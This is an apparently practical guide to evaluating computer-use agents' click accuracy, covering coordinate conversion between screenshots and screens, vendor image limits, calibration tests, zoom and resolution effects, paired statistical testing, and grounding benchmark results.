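Most training examples and grounding tests involve a single click on a button or icon, but real work also requires dragging, selecting text and drawing. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, on nearly 200 tasks on a Windows computer. In office work, the model's main source of error was acting in the wrong place on the screen, and it failed far more often on complex actions than on simple clicks.

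The researchers, several of them at Microsoft, then built CUActSpot, a set of 206 items involving buttons, text, tables, drawings and photographs. A model might have to place the cursor between two words, drag a video's progress bar to a given time, or trace the outline of an object. A drag passes only if its points land in the right regions. Some items also have forbidden regions, so a model can't score by clicking everywhere.

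They also ran OSWorld with GPT-5.4 planning every step and different models finding the position for each action.

| Model that finds the position | ScreenSpot-Pro (single clicks) | CUActSpot (clicks, drags, drawing) | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B, the researchers' model | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |

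The two models with the best click scores completed the fewest tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores far higher than GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro, but that benchmark also measures only single clicks.

More training on clicks can make a model worse at other actions. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on click examples from common software, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its CUActSpot score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. On items that involve text, which test the kind of skill an agent needs to replace a street name in an address form, the score fell from 34.4% to 18.8%.

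Greater variety in the training data helped more than extra examples of one kind. The researchers trained their model on 20 kinds of task, and it solved at least one example of 27 of the 33 kinds in CUActSpot, so it could combine some skills. But they advise treating clicks on filled and empty table cells as different tasks, because training on one doesn't teach the other.

Artificial practice environments can supply the missing examples. Xu and colleagues built some for scrolling, dragging and editing documents. When they left recordings from these environments out of the training data, their model's score on an internal test of such desktop tasks fell from 75.4% to 42.0%, and its score on an internal test of popular Chinese phone apps fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

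CUActSpot covers only mouse actions. A model that drags well with a mouse may still have trouble with a long press followed by a swipe, so the shop has to test touch gestures itself.

### What to look for in published results

An evaluator should look for a separate score for each platform. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) provides a test that covers Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android and the web. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct scores 86.84% overall on its grounding section, but on the advanced items it scores 90.61% for iOS and 67.35% for Linux.

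One test per platform may not be enough to rank two models. On AndroidWorld, the 8B-Thinking version of GUI-Owl-1.5 scores 71.6% and the 32B-Instruct version scores 69.8%. On MobileWorld, which also requires the agent to use external tools, the 8B-Thinking version falls behind, with 33.3% against 46.8%. The shop's agent will work only through the screen, so AndroidWorld is the closer match in that respect.

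Training resolutions show which screens are likely to be unfamiliar to the model. Lian and colleagues list training resolutions of 1920×1080 for desktops and 1080×2400 for phones. A model trained at these sizes may cope with a narrow browser window on a desktop, but its scores don't show that it can. The evaluator should also find out what image size the model received in the published test, because the shop's harness may shrink screenshots further.

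Tablets need a separate score, and none of the three training studies reports one. A score for "iOS" or "Android" doesn't isolate tablet performance, since both systems also run on phones. A tablet often combines the wide layout of a desktop page with the gestures of a phone, and a model's training data may include these only separately. Few of the shop's sessions are on tablets, so it could reasonably leave tablets out of the first release if it finds no model with evidence of tablet performance.

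The action set is the easiest item to check. Lian and colleagues' phone model can tap, long-press, swipe, type, press system buttons, wait and ask the user a question. It can't pinch, for example to zoom in on a map of collection points. The shop can list the actions its 40 tasks need and compare them with those the model and the harness support, without running any tests.

If a developer doesn't publish these details, the shop can run ten of its tasks at widths of 390, 768 and 1,280 units before it pays for the full grid. This trial would expose a model that fails almost everything on phones, like the one Lian and colleagues trained only on desktops. It would be too small to reliably distinguish a model that completes 80% of tasks from one that completes 90%.

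## Checking that clicks land where the model intends

Before the shop tests its 40 tasks, it should check that the agent's clicks land where the model intends. A model can find the right point in a screenshot and still miss if the harness converts that point to the wrong position on the real screen, which can make a good model look useless. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked models for positions in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly gave them on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1%. Converting its output raised the score to 78.1%. Qwen3.8 Max made the same mistake, and its score rose from 2.8% to 55.4% after conversion.

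### From the screen to the model and back

A click depends on six stages, and each can introduce an error.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness takes a screenshot, often in physical pixels | The screenshot covers only part of the area where clicks can land |
| Resizing | The harness or the vendor's server shrinks the image | Detail disappears, or the harness doesn't know the new size |
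| Division into patches | The model splits the image into small squares and processes each as one unit | A tiny icon fills only a fraction of a patch |
| Prediction | The model writes a pair of coordinates | It picks the wrong element, or a point just beside the right one |
| Conversion | The harness translates the coordinates into the units of the tool that performs the click | The harness uses the wrong size, scaling or offset |
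| Dispatch | The tool sends the click to the browser or operating system | The page has changed since the screenshot |

For the horizontal position, the conversion is

X = O + (x − P) × W / w

Here x is the model's coordinate in image pixels, and P is the width of any padding to the left of the screen content. The content is w pixels wide in the image and W units wide in the click tool's coordinates. O is the offset, the distance from the click tool's zero point to the content's left edge. The vertical formula is the same, but uses heights and the padding and offset at the top.

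Some models return normalised coordinates, which run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. If the whole image, including padding, is F pixels wide, a normalised value n corresponds to x = n × F / 1000, and the first formula then applies. Without padding, the two steps reduce to

X = O + n × W / 1000

Click coordinates need an offset if, for example, the screenshot shows only a web page but the click tool measures from the corner of the desktop. If the page starts at (100, 135) on the desktop and the screenshot hasn't been resized, a click at (300, 200) in the screenshot should land at (400, 335) on the desktop.

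A harness that centres a tall phone screenshot in a square image adds padding on both sides. If the screenshot is 462 pixels wide and the image is 1000×1000, each side has 269 pixels of padding. On a phone 390 units wide, a click at x = 500 in the image maps to x = (500 − 269) × 390 / 462 = 195, the horizontal middle of the phone's screen.

Shrinking a screenshot of a large screen makes clicks less accurate, even if the harness converts the coordinates correctly. When a harness reduces a 3840×2160 screenshot to 1280×720, converting the model's coordinates back to the real screen multiplies any error by 3. If the model aims 5 pixels to one side of an icon's centre, the click lands 15 pixels from the centre on the real screen, which misses an icon 24 pixels wide. If the harness had sent a 2576×1449 image, the same 5-pixel error would have become about 7.5 pixels, and the click would have hit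 the icon.

Click coordinates on a phone may need conversion even if nobody resizes the screenshot. A phone with a viewport of 390×844 layout units and a display scaling of 3 produces a 1170×2532 screenshot. If the model picks the image point (600, 1500) and the click tool works in layout units, the harness must divide by 3 and send (200, 500). Without the conversion, the tap would fall outside the viewport, which is easy to notice. The error is harder to notice if the model picks (300, 600), which should become (100, 200). Both points are inside the viewport, so an unconverted tap could press a different button. Some click tools expect physical pixels, and for those the harness should send the image coordinates unchanged.

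### Image limits and coordinate conventions

The three main vendors use two coordinate conventions, and their image limits depend on the model and settings.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Pixels of the screenshot sent | Pixels of the screenshot sent | Grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction |
| Image size | Claude 4.7 and later: longer side up to 2,576 pixels, at most 4,784 patches. Older models: 1,568 pixels, 1,568 patches | Depends on the "detail" setting; "original" suits clicking | No display size to declare; Google's example uses a 1440×900 viewport |
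| Main risk | An old harness, or a switch between old and new models | The "high" setting, which can shrink the image | A wrong screen size in the harness |

Anthropic's *Vision* gives the size of Claude's patches as 28×28 pixels, so the 8-pixel icon above covers about a twelfth of one patch. The limit on patches often shrinks a screenshot more than the limit on length does. For older Claude models, a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456×819, although the length limit alone would allow 1568×882. A harness that scaled clicks from the larger size would place each one about 7% closer to the top-left corner than the model intended.

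Claude also pads images at the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains, so the 819-pixel height becomes 840. If the harness converted coordinates using 840 instead of 819, a click at the bottom of a 1080-pixel-high screen would land 27 pixels too high.

Changing the model can therefore break a working harness. Under Anthropic's formula, the 1170×2532 phone screenshot stays at full size for the newer models but shrinks to 725×1568 for the older ones. The factor for converting horizontal positions is 390/1170 for the newer models and 390/725 for the older ones.

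Anthropic's servers used to shrink oversized screenshots from computer-use agents without warning. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies the resulting mismatch between the original screenshot and the image the model sees as the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The current version of the tool returns an error instead, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. By default, the servers still resize oversized screenshots sent as ordinary images, but teams can request an error instead.

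OpenAI's computer tool gets the screen size from the screenshot. Orgo's *openai computer use*, a guide from a company that hosts computers for agents, advises sending screenshots at their original size with the "original" setting. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* recommends the "high" setting only for tasks that don't need original resolution or precise coordinates. It also shows an image's dimensions after resizing, so a team can check its screenshots in advance. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the interface. Those programs can still click at screenshot coordinates, so the team still needs to check where the clicks land.

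Google's *Computer use* leaves the harness to convert grid coordinates to pixels. The grid is coarse on large screens, with neighbouring points 3.84 pixels apart on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. That is precise enough for a button, but perhaps not for the line between two spreadsheet columns, which may be only 1 to 3 pixels wide.

### A calibration test

A calibration test has the agent click targets whose positions the team already knows. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?* suggested this basic approach of sampling known points to work out the coordinate transformation.

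1. Build a plain page with nine numbered targets, at 10%, 50% and 90% of the viewport's width and height. Add a script that records where each click arrives.
2. Test the harness without the model. Give it each target's true position in the image and check that the click arrives at the target's centre. Any miss must come from the harness or the click tool.
3. Ask the model to click each target five times. Log the coordinates it returns, the converted coordinates and the position that the page records.
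4. Subtract each target's position from the recorded position, and compare the errors across the page.

The table gives invented horizontal positions for a page 1,280 units wide.

| Fault | Target at 128 | Target at 640 | Target at 1,152 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 20 units | 148 | 660 | 1,172 | The same error everywhere |
| Scale of 0.8 | 102 | 512 | 922 | The error grows from left to right |
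| Random error | 134 | 631 | 1,156 | The error varies, and changes when the model tries again |

Fitting the line recorded position = a × target position + b to the clicks separates the three faults. With an offset, a stays at 1 and b is 20. With the scale error, a is 0.8 and b is 0. Random errors scatter the clicks around the line.

An offset usually means the harness hasn't accounted for a window's position, a toolbar or padding. A scale error means it has used the wrong size. Orgo's *gemini computer use* describes a harness that assumes a width of 1,024 pixels on a 1,280-pixel screen, so a click meant for a button 1,200 pixels from the left lands near 960. No error message appears, and the agent seems to be confidently clicking the wrong thing.

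Testing clicks on a single target can't show whether a miss comes from a fixed offset or a scale error. Anthropic's troubleshooting table lists clicks that are consistently off in one direction as a sign of missing scaling, but failing to account for a toolbar produces the same symptom. The test needs targets in different parts of the page to show whether the error grows, as it would with a scale error.

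The team can use the random errors to estimate how large a target has to be. If 95% of clicks land within 8 units of the centre in each direction, a checkbox 16 units wide will receive about 95% of the clicks meant for it. If a task needs ten such clicks, the chance that they all land is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), unless the agent notices its misses and tries again.

The second step needs no calls to the model, so the shop can run it cheaply in all 13 configurations. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the screenshot size or the click tool.

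### Small targets and unstable predictions

Once the conversion is correct, the remaining errors come mainly from the model. *PointerBench* contains 1,500 single-step items, each with a 1024×768 screenshot. The table shows the success rates of three leading models from earlier in 2026, all of which now have successors.

| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet cell | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
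| Spreadsheet edge or resize handle | 91.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Text element in a professional program | 92.9% | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| Icon in a professional program | 71.1% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Word in a document | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Single character | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Cursor position in text | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |

The row for cursor positions is based on 187 items, compared with only 27 for single characters. No leading model reached 50% when placing the cursor directly before, after or between words. The shop's agent should therefore correct a misspelt street name by selecting the whole field and retyping it, which avoids placing the cursor inside a word.

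On average, models were 10.7 percentage points less accurate on the smallest quarter of targets than on the largest quarter. Icons, such as the pencil in the shop's phone layout, add another difficulty because the model must know what the picture means.

Predictions can also shift after changes to a screenshot that a person would barely notice. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MVP*, tested GTA1-7B, a small open model, on ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots of professional software, with and without an added 28-pixel border. The border moved the predicted points by 193 pixels on average, far more than the size of a typical target. Some predictions probably jumped to another part of the screen while others hardly moved.

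The model's accuracy on a single prediction was 49.8%. The border changed 7.8% of the items from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong, so about 15% of the outcomes changed while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. An evaluator who compared only the two averages would have concluded that the border made no difference.

If an item counts as solved when either prediction is right, accuracy rises to 57.5%. No method that chooses between the two predictions can exceed this, because reaching it requires picking the right one every time only one is right. An agent has to choose without the target location that the benchmark uses for scoring, and choosing at random would give about 50%.

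Zhang and colleagues found that the jumps were larger on high-resolution screens and for small targets. They blame a shortage of such examples in training data and the difficulty of turning an image into coordinates written as text, where neighbouring positions such as 999 and 1000 may share no digits. The leading models score much higher on ScreenSpot-Pro and may be steadier. A team can easily check this by adding a border to its own calibration page.

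### Lowering the resolution and zooming in

The simplest remedy for small targets is to lower the display resolution. If an operator sets the display to 1280×720, the screenshot doesn't need resizing, so a 24-pixel icon stays 24 pixels wide. Less of the page fits on the screen, though, so the agent has to scroll more. In May, Anthropic recommended starting at 1280×720 for most of its models and at 1920×1080 for Claude Opus 4.7, and advised against going below 960×540. These recommendations concern click accuracy, so success on whole tasks, for example at 4K, needs a separate test.

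Browser zoom also makes targets bigger, but at 200% a window 1,280 units wide is laid out as if it were 640 wide. That is below the shop's breakpoint of 768, so the page switches to its narrow layout.

Zooming into the screenshot doesn't change the page. Anthropic's zoom action shows Claude a region of the screen at full resolution, but Claude still gives click coordinates relative to the full screenshot. A harness can also crop the screenshot and ask the model for a point in the crop. The conversion formula still works, with the crop's corner as the offset.

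Choosing how far to zoom is difficult because a tighter crop enlarges the target but removes more of its surroundings. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on five grounding benchmarks, using crops centred on the known target. Accuracy was highest when the crop kept between 6.25% and 25% of the screenshot's area, and fell when it kept less.

The share of the crop that the target filled was a better guide to whether cropping would help than the crop's size was. When cropping corrected an error, the target typically filled 0.32% of the first crop that worked. The benefit shrank once the target filled more than about 2% of the crop, and beyond about 5% cropping reduced accuracy. A 24×24-pixel icon fills 0.32% of a crop of roughly 566×318 pixels and 5% of one of roughly 143×81.

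In the shop's list of addresses, zooming in too far on a pencil icon can crop out the address label. The icons all look the same, so the model then can't tell which one belongs to the home address. But most models also became less accurate when the researchers added more surroundings, by placing unrelated screenshots around the original without shrinking it.

A suitable crop corrected 24.1% of the errors and spoiled 1.3% of the correct predictions. These figures are a best case, because a real agent has to find the region before it can crop it. *DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's first guess to choose the region. It crops an area half the size of the image around that guess, asks the model again, and repeats this up to seven times. It stops when two successive guesses are closer together than a sixth of the image's diagonal. The method also searches for text and icons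 separately, and it raised the accuracy of OS-Atlas-7B, an early open model, from 18.9% to 49.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. If the first guess is far off, the crop may not contain the target, and later rounds can't recover it.

Some simpler tricks didn't work. Anthropic found no consistent gain from cutting the screenshot into tiles or from drawing a coordinate grid over it.

### Combining several views

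*MVP* combines several predictions of where to click. It uses the model's internal attention scores to find parts of the screenshot that seem relevant to the instruction, then crops and enlarges them. The model predicts a point in each crop and in the full image, and the method returns the centre of the largest cluster of points. It uses the largest cluster because correct predictions fall within the same element, while wrong ones tend to scatter.

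This raised accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7% for GTA1-7B and from 55.3% to 74.0% for the larger Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct. GTA1-7B could exceed the earlier ceiling of 57.5% because that ceiling applied to two particular predictions, and the enlarged crops gave the model new information.

The enlargement may matter more than the voting. Liu and colleagues sampled eight predictions from an unchanged screenshot and instruction. The share of items with at least one correct prediction was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a single prediction. But picking the most central of the eight predictions changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When a single prediction was wrong but at least one of the eight was correct, often only one or two were correct, so the most central prediction was wrong.

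Each extra view adds one prediction per click. The method also requires access to the model's attention scores, so it suits open models that a team runs itself.

Describing the target in more detail is often an easier fix. In *ScaleDiag*, adding the target's appearance and its position relative to its neighbours raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 69.1%. GPT-5.2 wrote these descriptions after seeing the target highlighted, so an agent may gain less from descriptions it writes itself. If one model plans the steps and another finds the points, the planner should still describe the target as "the pencil icon to the right of the home address" rather than "the edit button".

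### Working without coordinates

Structured access lets an agent identify a control by name instead of by position, which removes the coordinate conversion from the agent's work.

| Kind of access | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | The list of controls that software provides for screen readers | Missing or unhelpful labels |
| Page code | The text, links and form fields of a web page | Hidden or duplicate elements, and content drawn as an image |
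| Command line | Text output from the operating system and its files | No view of pictures, or of details that appear only on the screen |

OpenAI's browser tools can give the model a list of labeled fields and buttons. The model then outputs a command to click the "Create badge" button, and the harness finds that button.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) compares agents that use Android's command line with agents that use the screen. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, using the command line, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks and 51.9% of MobileWorld's. The best screen-based agent that the researchers ran themselves, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%. The researchers present the interface as the main difference, but the models also differ. A fair test would give Opus 4.7 the same tasks through screenshots.

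Their study is more informative about what the command line can reach. With the help of an AI model, the researchers wrote working command-line solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of MobileWorld's 117. The remaining tasks included reading a receipt from a photograph, drawing freehand, and finding a shopping-cart total that the app shows only on the screen.

The command line is unlikely to suit the shop, because customers would have to give an agent deep access to their phones. Page code is more practical for an agent that runs in the browser. Screen size still matters, though, because the code may contain a menu for wide screens and another for narrow ones, with only one visible at a given width. An agent that reads only the code could try to click the hidden one.

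The shop can also keep using screenshots and check each click against the page code. OpenAI's sample harness looks up the position of the permitted button and rejects any click outside it. It repeats the check just before clicking, in case the page has moved. This works for a few sensitive controls that the shop knows in advance, such as "Delete address", and catches both conversion errors and bad predictions for them.

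## Measuring the effect of resolution and zoom

Once clicks land at the coordinates the model outputs, the shop can measure how much the screen affects the agent's success. It can use paired tests that change only one condition, but a new resolution often changes the pixel count, element size and layout together.

### Changing one thing at a time

The shop can use four conditions to examine separately the changes that occur when a customer replaces an ordinary monitor with a 4K one and leaves display scaling off. The example in the table is an icon 24 units wide, in screenshots that the harness sends at full size.

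| Condition | Screen | Display scaling | Browser window | Icon width in pixels | Icon's share of screen width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1920×1080 | 1 | Full screen, 1,920 units wide | 24 | 1.25% |
| B | 3840×2160 | 2 | Full screen, 1,920 units wide | 48 | 1.25% |
| C | 3840×2160 | 1 | A quarter of the screen, 1,920 units wide | 24 | 0.63% |
| D | 3840×2160 | 1 | Full screen, 3,840 units wide | 24 | 0.63% |

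Comparing A with B tests the effect of extra pixels, because the page and its proportions stay the same. Comparing A with C tests the effect of relative size, because the 24-pixel icon stays the same but the screen is twice as wide in C. Comparing C with D tests the effect of layout, because the page spreads out to fill the wider window. If success rises from A to B, larger screenshots may be worth their cost. If success falls from A to C, the shop can enlarge the interface or let the agent zoom into screenshots.

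If the harness shrinks every screenshot to the same width, A and B look nearly identical to the model, so the team should log the size of every image the model receives.

Two simpler tests don't need a 4K screen. The first is to shrink the screenshot in the harness, which removes pixels without changing the page's proportions or layout. The second is to change the browser zoom, which changes both the size of elements and the layout width. At 70% zoom, the width rises from 1,280 to about 1,829 units. The shop's page keeps its wide layout, but lines may wrap differently and more content fits on the screen.

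Results from whole tasks are noisy because one early missed click changes every later screen. Single steps are easier to start with. The shop saves the page at each step, writes an instruction such as "click the Edit link beside the home address", and marks the target's outline. The agent passes if it clicks inside the outline. If the 40 tasks have about five steps each, the shop will have about 200 pairs of pages and instructions.

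### Net change, flip rate and McNemar's test

The table gives invented results for the 200 steps at 100% and 70% zoom.

| | Right at 70% zoom | Wrong at 70% zoom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 100% zoom | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Wrong at 100% zoom | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 87% at normal zoom to 80% at 70% zoom, a net change of -7 percentage points. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose outcome changed in either direction. Of the 200 pairs, 24 went from correct to incorrect and 10 went from incorrect to correct, so the flip rate is 17%. If 17 steps had flipped each way, the flip rate would have been the same, but the net change would have been zero.

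McNemar's test estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a net change. It ignores the 166 steps whose outcome stayed the same. If zoom made no difference, each of the 34 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 has a probability of about 2.4%, so by the usual 5% convention the loss is statistically significant. With 25 or more flips, testers often use an approximation:

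χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|24 − 10| − 1)² / 34 ≈ 4.97

Here b is the number of steps that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. If the shop had measured the same 87% and 80% on two separate sets of 200 steps, the difference would have narrowly missed significance. Even with pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 13 points. Smaller tests can detect only very large effects. At the same flip rate, 40 pairs would produce about seven flips, and the result would be significant only if all seven went in the same direction.

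Flips can also occur when the screen stays the same, because a model may answer differently each time. If an agent gets a step right in 90% of runs, then 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), one of two runs under identical conditions will get it right and the other will get it wrong. The shop should therefore run the normal condition twice and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate between the normal and zoomed pages.

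McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but steps on the same page may succeed or fail together. *GroundCascade* (2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark with 5,479 instructions on only 1,156 distinct images. It computes confidence intervals by drawing whole images at random, 10,000 times, and measuring how much the difference in accuracy varies. The shop can do the same with its pages.

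### What zoom, restyling and wording did to three small models

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on 390 steps from archived websites. They rendered each page in four versions: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with random visual styles and reordered buttons. They checked by hand that the target and instruction were correct in every version.

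Each step had a direct instruction that named the target, such as the "Submit" button, and a relational instruction that gave only the target's position, such as the button above "Email".

The three models each have seven billion parameters and share a base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was trained extensively on interfaces after that, and GTA1-7B builds on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The researchers ran each model with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the table shows the average of the two conditions.

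| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The drop was significant in every case except Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct instructions. The flips differ among the three alterations in a way that accuracy alone does not reveal.

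| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net change | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | −5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | −1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | −0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Restyling changed almost as many answers as zooming out did, but with no clear net loss, much like the added border in the *MVP* experiments. Individual steps can still go wrong when the average stays steady, and the error could be serious if the step is "Delete address".

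The totals count the same 390 steps 12 times, once for each combination of model, instruction type and reasoning setting, so the flips aren't independent. McNemar's formula assumes they are, so the apparently significant value of about 4.7 it gives for 378 and 320 is unreliable. The 12 separate tests are a better guide, and one significant result in 12 is not much more than chance would produce.

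Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where elements appear at a fixed scale. In some failures, the model clicked where the target had been before the zoom. Smaller targets could also explain the failures, since zooming out changes both size and position. Small text is a less likely cause, because shrinking the text alone did not significantly reduce performance.

The wording of instructions affected accuracy far more than zoom did. Replacing the target's name with its relative position lowered accuracy by 27 points for GTA1-7B, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5-7B's gap from 63 points to 49, but it made GTA1-7B less accurate under every condition.

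This doesn't contradict the earlier advice to add a target's position to its description, because relational instructions in *GUI-Perturbed* replace the name altogether.

### Why a zoomed page also corrects some errors

A target's position on the screen may explain why zoom corrects some predictions and spoils others. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed the same icons at 1,600 positions on 3360×1924-pixel screenshots. All five open models they tested, including GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, missed more often in some regions, and these "blind zones" differed from model to model.

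The researchers then shifted real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro so that whatever moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a model's blind zones lowered its accuracy by 17.6 points on average, while moving them out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that didn't cross a zone's boundary changed average accuracy by less than a point, so the shifting itself had little effect.

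Zooming out moves most of the elements on a page. This probably moves some into a blind zone and others out of one, which would produce flips in both directions. Neither group tested this link directly, but the shop can look for it by plotting its misses by screen position.

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating element size. They tested 12 models with 1,712 descriptions of 100 elements in Windows programs. All 12 models missed more often when they showed each program as a smaller window on a desktop background, much like condition C. The miss rate of OpenAI's Operator, an agent from 2025, rose from 13.5% to 33.1%, and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 20.6% to 38.9%.

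The program's layout was identical in both versions, so rearranged controls can't explain the loss. The background may still have distracted the models, and it moved the targets as well as shrinking them. Cropping the original screenshot around the target didn't clearly help, and most models missed more often. Many of the descriptions refer to neighbouring elements, and cropping doesn't make those relationships easier to understand.

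### Whether training on altered pages helps

Wang and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on zoomed and restyled pages. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which needs little compute and leaves the original model fixed while training a small set of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total. They compared different kinds of alteration, different amounts of data, and artificial versus real examples.

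| Training data | Accuracy on original pages | Loss at 70% zoom, direct | Loss at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500 restyled pages | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 6,500 pages with zoom or smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 6,500 pages with all alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 25,000 mixed pages, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points |
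| 25,000 mixed pages, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 25,000 real examples from other datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

No version became meaningfully more robust to zoom, even after training on zoomed pages. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline with 25,000 examples to the larger amount of data. The number of passes may matter more, since one pass over the artificial data lowered the score by 0.4 points and three passes lowered it by 1.9. Real examples didn't help either, so the training method is a more likely cause than the artificial data.

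Li and colleagues had more success with a different model and dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on about 101,000 click examples raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.3% to 59.5%. Accuracy rose to 60.4% when they added copies with randomly moved targets, and to 61.5% when they moved the targets into the model's blind zones instead. Most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, and choosing blind zones over random positions added about one point.

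It is also hard to train a model to complete whole tasks reliably when the resolution changes. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the screen resolution during OSWorld tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate fell from 24.2% to 11.7%. They then trained the model under various disturbances and added a second model to watch for problems. This raised success on the normal screen to 27.8%, but success after a resolution change reached only 12.5%. A company that finds a weakness at one screen size should therefore try changing the zoom, screenshot or model before it pays for training.

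### What seven-billion-parameter models reveal about the leaders

The models tested in *GUI-Perturbed* are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. On the fine targets in *PointerBench*, at a fixed 1024×768, Sacco and colleagues measured scores of 40.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 50.1% for GTA1-7B, compared with 83.2% for Claude Fable 5. The gap is just as wide on large screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots go up to 5120×2880 pixels according to *GUI-Libra* (2026), GTA1-7B gets about half of the items right, while *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra.

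High accuracy limits how often answers can flip. Every flip requires an error in one of the two conditions, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that errs 2% of the time in each condition can flip on at most 4% of steps.

More instability is possible when accuracy is around 90%. With direct instructions, GTA1-7B had an error rate of 7.2% on original pages and 10.8% at 70% zoom, so its flip rate could have been as high as 18%. The measured rate was 10.3%.

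The small models' results are a reason to include zoom and relational wording as test conditions. But we can't use them to predict whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would lose eight points at 70% zoom, or any at all. Wang and colleagues tested one family of models, only on websites, and did not test any commercial agents.

### From 1024×768 to 4K

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents on 226 tasks at 1024×768, 1920×1080 and 4K. The 136 simple tasks involve controls such as date pickers, menus and tables. The 90 complex tasks include copying data between sources and working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. Agents had to click by coordinates, and a program checked the final state.

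The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and they tested UiPath's agent alongside two competitors. UiPath's agent plans with a general model and finds each click position with a combination of UI-TARS-7B and a UiPath vision model.

| Agent | Simple, 1024×768 | Simple, 1080p | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024×768 | Complex, 1080p | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
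| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

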